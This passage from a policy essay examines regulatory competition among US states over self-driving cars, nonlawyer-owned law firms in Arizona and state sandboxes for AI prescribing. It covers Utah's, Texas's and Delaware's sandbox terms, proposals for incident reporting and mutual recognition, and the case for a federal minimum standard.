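Uber told the NTSB about 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, across all its test sites, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, so the list would not necessarily have predicted the death. But Arizona had no routine way to receive this information before the fatal crash, and the death was the first clear signal its officials could act on.

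The Tempe test might not have gone better under California's rules. California's permit mostly required insurance, trained drivers and reports, so a company could have met those conditions and still had a distracted driver. The stronger argument is that the kind of application the NTSB later recommended would have required Uber to explain how it planned to keep its drivers attentive. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one.

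### Did other states follow?

Some states did loosen their rules. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies run cars without a driver, required no state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Florida passed a similarly permissive law in 2019. These laws are roughly what a race between states would have produced, but they do not prove there was one, because legislators had other reasons to want driverless cars, including road safety and mobility for disabled people.

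California followed them only partly. In April 2018 it began accepting applications for tests with nobody in the driver's seat, but it kept its permits and reporting rules. The industry stayed, with about 50 companies holding California testing permits at the time of the Tempe crash. The state's engineers, investors and large market gave companies stronger reasons to stay than lighter rules elsewhere gave them to leave. A small state has less to offer, so it may be more tempted to compete by loosening its rules.

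California's permits mattered beyond the state. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and accused the company of not initially showing officials the dragging. Cruise disputed this account.

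California's suspension of Cruise applied only in that state, but within days the company stopped driverless operations across the country. The strictest state had effectively protected people in states with looser rules, the opposite of a race to the bottom. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Federal reporting also helped. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems in every state. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The main weakness of the data is that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so a company with 100 crashes could be very safe or very dangerous.

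Texas later moved towards stricter rules, passing a law in 2025 that required companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a driver. By then driverless cars were already on Texas streets. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that its bus cameras had caught cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem.

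### What Waymo's record adds

Arizona's light rules also let in Waymo, the most successful company in the industry, which opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco until August 2023. By then, Arizonans had had the service for almost three years, and other states could watch what happened.

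In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

Several of the researchers work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. Even so, this is far better evidence than any state has about AI prescribing, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, which lets outsiders check much of the crash count, and serious injuries are hard to hide.

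The evidence on deaths is still limited. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below the national average.

Arizona applied the same rules to Waymo and Uber, so the safety of its residents depended mostly on each company's own caution. Some firms are more careful than others, and a state that relies on their caution will tend to learn from accidents which ones are careless.

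### Arizona's law firms and other states' clients

A car crash harms people where the car is, but legal work can affect people much further away. Arizona had 19 alternative business structures (ABSs), which are law firms with nonlawyer owners, in 2022 and 136 by April 2025, according to LawNext's account of the Stanford study. Utah's legal sandbox shrank over the same period.

Most of the Arizona firms are fairly conventional. All but two of the 136 employ lawyers to provide legal services. About 64% are traditional law firms that changed their structure, often to bring in new owners or capital. Another 21 are companies such as LegalZoom that sell documents and have added legal advice. Some combine law with another service, such as accounting or end-of-life planning.

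The worry is about injury claims. LawNext reports that 75 of the firms planned to do at least some personal injury or other work in which the lawyer takes a share of the winnings. Litigation funders, venture capital or private equity clearly owned 17 firms, and 14 of those (82%) planned to do this kind of work, compared with 61 of the other 119 (51%). Outside investors therefore seem particularly interested in injury claims, although 17 firms are too few for a very precise comparison.

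Mass tort litigation, in which thousands of people make similar claims about a product such as a drug or a medical implant, suits a firm based in one state with clients in many. The firm can advertise nationally, sign up clients and work with lawyers in the clients' home states, and federal courts often bring the cases together before one judge. Arizona allows firms to raise money from investors, but most of the country's potential clients live in other states.

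The US Chamber of Commerce warned that Arizona was "unintentionally making itself the mass torts capital of the United States". The Chamber represents businesses that mass tort lawyers sue, so it would probably dislike Arizona's mass tort firms even if they served their clients well. More money for injury claims could help people with valid cases who would otherwise never find a lawyer. It could also encourage firms to collect as many claims as possible and give each client little attention.

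The evidence does not yet show which effect is larger. The Stanford study found little harm and the *Arizona Republic* found more, but neither had comparable figures for ordinary injury firms, which also advertise aggressively and sometimes mistreat clients. A useful study would compare how much clients with similar injuries from the same mass tort received after fees, how long they waited and how often their lawyer spoke to them.

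So Arizona's law firms meet most of the conditions for a race. A firm can start with little more than an Arizona licence and a lawyer in the state, Arizona gains investment, and unhappy clients elsewhere don't vote there. But other states have not rushed to copy Arizona. Indiana and Minnesota have considered legal sandboxes, and Washington has approved one, which LawNext describes as modelled on Utah's approach of requiring firms to report on their services.

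California, by contrast, passed a law in October 2025 that restricts its lawyers from sharing fees with alternative business structures in other states. California could not change Arizona's rules, but it could control the California lawyers whom Arizona firms need as partners. The law cuts Californians off from good firms as well as protecting them from bad ones.

Arizona might be better described as a haven than as the leader of a race to lower standards. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a haven can harm people in other states indefinitely even if no other state lowers its standards.

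### Who has followed Utah in medicine

Many states are interested in AI sandboxes, but that interest has produced little so far. HIT Consultant (2026) reported in January that Arizona, Texas and Wyoming were developing AI sandboxes and that Utah's data was meant to help them. A few months later, Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that Wyoming was one of only two states that had not introduced any AI legislation affecting health care in the previous two and a half years. In July, the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) wrote that a growing number of states were interested in using sandboxes to give patients access to AI care.

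In early 2026, legislators in Arizona, Illinois, New Hampshire and Virginia introduced sandbox bills. The New Hampshire and Virginia bills were general. The other two were narrower and, in one respect, stricter than Utah's original agreement with Doctronic. Arizona's bill would allow tests of AI on tasks close to nursing and require applicants to have an agreement with an accredited nursing school to evaluate or oversee the test. Illinois's would permit AI-assisted therapy only within a qualified research programme, with informed consent and access to a licensed professional. These conditions suggest that attracting firms was not the legislators' only aim.

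Other states have tightened their rules. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Delaware law of April 2026 that bars any nonhuman entity from being licensed as a doctor, physician assistant or nurse. Tennessee now prohibits companies from advertising AI as qualified to act as a licensed mental health professional. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2025, and five states did so in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). These laws mostly use the same power over professional licences that lets Utah grant its waivers.

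A Missouri bill was a response to an arrangement much like the Doctronic pilot. According to Manatt Health, it would stop the state's medical, dental, nursing and pharmacy boards from waiving any prescribing or dispensing rule, including those on renewals, for a company developing AI.

| State | Position on AI in clinical roles |
|---|---|
| Utah | Prescribing pilots under way; a clinician still authorised every Doctronic request in November 2026 |
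| Texas | General AI sandbox law in force since January 2026, with health care among its aims |
| Delaware | AI sandbox bill in draft; law against licensing AI as a doctor or nurse |
| Arizona, New Hampshire, Virginia | Sandbox bills introduced in early 2026 |
| Illinois | Restricts AI therapy; a 2026 bill would exempt supervised research |
| Missouri | A 2026 bill would forbid waivers for AI prescribing |
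| Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island | Restrict AI therapy |

Other states may have been slow to respond partly because Utah's pilots give them little to compete for. A software company doesn't have to leave Utah to serve patients in Texas, and it can enter a sandbox without moving many jobs. The main benefit to a state is the prestige of being first, which Utah already has. Other states can also wait for Utah's results, as Rose-Ackerman's argument predicts. But the pilot has no comparison group, so its results can't show whether AI renewals are safe, which weakens the case for waiting.

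Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, expects a patchwork of state rules over the next year or two. If every state sets its own conditions, technology companies may decide that smaller states are "not worth it", he told Tanner (2026) in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. He also pointed out that nobody has agreed how accurate a medical AI must be. A system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might be right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, and each state could set a different minimum.

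Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that by December Anderson was arguing that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work, more than policy. If Anderson is right, looser rules alone will not attract many hospitals, because hospitals also want evidence before relying on a product. Companies that sell directly to patients, such as Doctronic, face less of this pressure.

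### The Texas and Delaware terms

Texas is the state most likely to compete with Utah because it has a large market and a sandbox law already in force. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) lets a firm test an AI system without the state licence it would otherwise need. Neither the attorney general nor any state agency may penalise the firm for breaking a waived rule during the test. The state can't waive its core AI prohibitions, such as those on unlawful discrimination and on designing AI to encourage self-harm.

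The statute requires more regular reporting than Utah's does. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback, and the state's Department of Information Resources must report to the legislature every year. But the statute does not cap the number of customers or require prompt reporting of serious injuries, so a firm could wait until its next quarterly report to disclose one unless the department required it sooner.

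Little seems to have happened yet. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* describes a separate sandbox in which Texas agencies test AI for their own use. It also reports that the state had not yet appointed the council meant to advise on the sandbox for private firms.

Delaware's plan is the most unusual. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", a business managed by an AI agent, and test these companies in a sandbox. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that the bill was still a draft. The table compares the bill's terms as of June, taken from the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), with those of the two programmes already in law.

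| | Utah | Texas | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone using or planning to use AI in the state | Any person with an AI system to test | Entities organised under Delaware law |
| Time limit | Up to three years | Three years, longer for "good cause" | The whole programme ends after 30 months |
| Who must agree | The AI office and the agency concerned | The Department of Information Resources and each agency concerned | A committee with ten voting members; an agency can veto a waiver of its own rules |
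| Reports from firms | Set in each agreement | Every quarter | Periodic, with prompt notice of adverse events |
| Laws it can't waive | None listed | Core AI prohibitions | Criminal and consumer protection laws |

The change in Utah's time limit for agreements is consistent with a race between states. Utah originally allowed up to two years in total, Texas chose three in 2025, and Utah raised its limit to three in 2026. Utah also had a good practical reason for the change, because Doctronic used up part of its first year before it opened to patients. Without a statement from legislators that they were matching Texas, the sequence only suggests a race.

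Delaware has more to gain from competition than either of the others. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, and every applicant to the sandbox would have to be a Delaware entity. State senator Stephanie Hansen said the framework would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. When the governor approved work on the sandbox, CoastTV listed health care and financial services among the industries it was meant to support.

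Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, make a reasonable case for the new form of company. They argued in Fortune (2026) that giving an AI agent a legal identity would create a clear target for responsibility and damages. Someone harmed by an AI agent today might not know whom to sue. The new company would at least be an identifiable defendant, and the draft requires both the company and its owner to prove they have enough capital.

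The plan also raises several concerns. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that Patibanda-Sanchez, who set out the plan with an AI executive, would also run the programme. The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Ordinary companies also protect their owners, but they usually have human managers whom a court can hold personally responsible for their own wrongdoing.

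The draft would also make problems harder to see. Committee members would have to keep firms' records confidential, and Quinn reports that many records would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decision in court would not apply. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, though it could take longer. By comparison, a full assessment by Britain's FCA usually takes 8 to 12 weeks.

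The draft may also leave a gap in how it protects individuals. The committee must check that a firm's plan protects each "counterparty" if the test fails, but the draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals. Consumer law would still protect a person who bought something from an AI-run company, but the committee would not expressly have to consider that person when judging the plan. Legislators could easily fix this before they introduce the bill.

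The draft grants access only to "the market in this State". The company form would matter far more if Delaware later made it permanent, because American states generally recognise companies formed elsewhere and apply the home state's law to their internal affairs. An AI-run company could then form in Delaware and trade nationally, much as ordinary companies do now. Cary's argument would then apply again, with customers as well as shareholders at risk.

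The April law prevents Delaware from licensing an AI doctor, but the sandbox could in principle waive the licence requirement for a company. The state's medical regulators could veto the waiver, and given the new law they probably would.

### Keeping the harm at home

If a state lets participants serve only its own residents, the first table in the two-state example looks more like the second. The Doctronic agreement has this rule, so if the AI harms people, most of them will be able to complain to Utah's legislators.

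This rule doesn't address harm that residents don't notice, which is the larger problem for prescriptions. It also leaves a small gap, raised by Quarles, when patients transfer AI renewals to pharmacies in other states. Utah could close most of this gap by requiring a standard label that stays with every AI renewal when it moves between pharmacies.

However, regulators would learn slowly from a test limited to one small state. For legal services, the rule would also exclude out-of-state clients who want to use an Arizona firm and have no good alternative at home. Arizona could instead let firms serve people elsewhere but require them to report on those clients separately, and pass complaints to regulators in the client's state.

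### Sharing incident reports

NHTSA's crash reports are the obvious template for reporting harms from medical AI. Every state with an AI prescriber could require the same report within a few days of a serious harm, listing the drug, the software version, the information the AI had and whether a doctor had reviewed the decision. Companies would also report how many prescriptions they had renewed, so that regulators could calculate a rate of harm. The crash reports don't allow this for cars because they leave out total miles driven.

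If a software version wrongly renewed blood thinners in Utah, Texas could stop using it before anyone there was hurt. Regulators could also combine cases. If five states each had 6,000 independently reviewed renewals of similar drugs, together they would have the 30,000 needed to reliably detect a harm that occurs once in 10,000 renewals.

Confidentiality rules are an obstacle to publishing incidents. Texas must protect participants' trade secrets and other sensitive information, and Delaware's committee members would have similar duties. A state could address this by admitting only participants that agree to have serious incidents published without patients' names.

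Reports would work less well for medicine than for cars, because patients don't notice some harms, whereas a crash is hard to miss. States would still need hospital records to find those harms. Sharing reports also doesn't solve the free-rider problem, since the state that pays for the best monitoring gives its results to everyone. Other states or the federal government could fairly share the cost.

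### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, a firm admitted to one state's sandbox could operate in the others without a full new application. Manatt encourages AI companies to push for this and suggests that states align their programmes to make it possible. Mutual recognition would help small states, where companies might otherwise not bother to apply, and would save several agencies from reviewing the same product.

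The danger of states recognising each other's decisions is that companies would apply wherever admission was easiest. If ten equally large states did this, the state that admitted a company would get all the publicity, and perhaps some jobs, but only a tenth of any harm. This is a worse version of the problem in the first table, and a strict state could no longer protect its residents by refusing the company.

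A safer model already exists for doctors. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, a doctor who meets a common standard can quickly get licences in other member states. Each state still issues its own licence, and the doctor must follow the law where the patient is. If the doctor's main state revokes or suspends their licence, their licences in other member states are automatically revoked or suspended too.

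An equivalent for AI could let states share the technical review of a product while each state decided which drugs to allow. A suspension in any member state could stop the product everywhere until the other members had reviewed the evidence. Companies might object that one nervous regulator could halt a good service nationwide, so the automatic suspension should probably be short.

### A federal minimum

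A federal minimum standard would let states add protections but not fall below a common level. Cary proposed such a standard for company law. It directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma because neither state can loosen its rules below that level to attract the other's firms. The federal bills that would override state AI laws differ because they could stop states from being stricter.

Federal device law may already contain part of a minimum standard for AI prescribing, but the FDA would have to enforce it. Experience with self-driving cars suggests that a written rule isn't enough by itself. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, NHTSA was inviting companies to submit safety assessments voluntarily. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them.

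The best objection to a federal standard is that nobody yet knows what it should be. If Congress had set one for driverless cars in 2018, just after the Tempe crash, it might have required a human driver in every car and delayed Waymo's service. In Callander and Harstad's model, it is similarly better to let states experiment before the central government harmonises their rules.

That objection applies more to some requirements than others. Congress could now require incident reports and an accuracy test before launch, because regulators would need that information whatever rule they eventually chose. It could postpone harder questions, such as which drugs an AI may renew without a doctor, until several states had comparable results.
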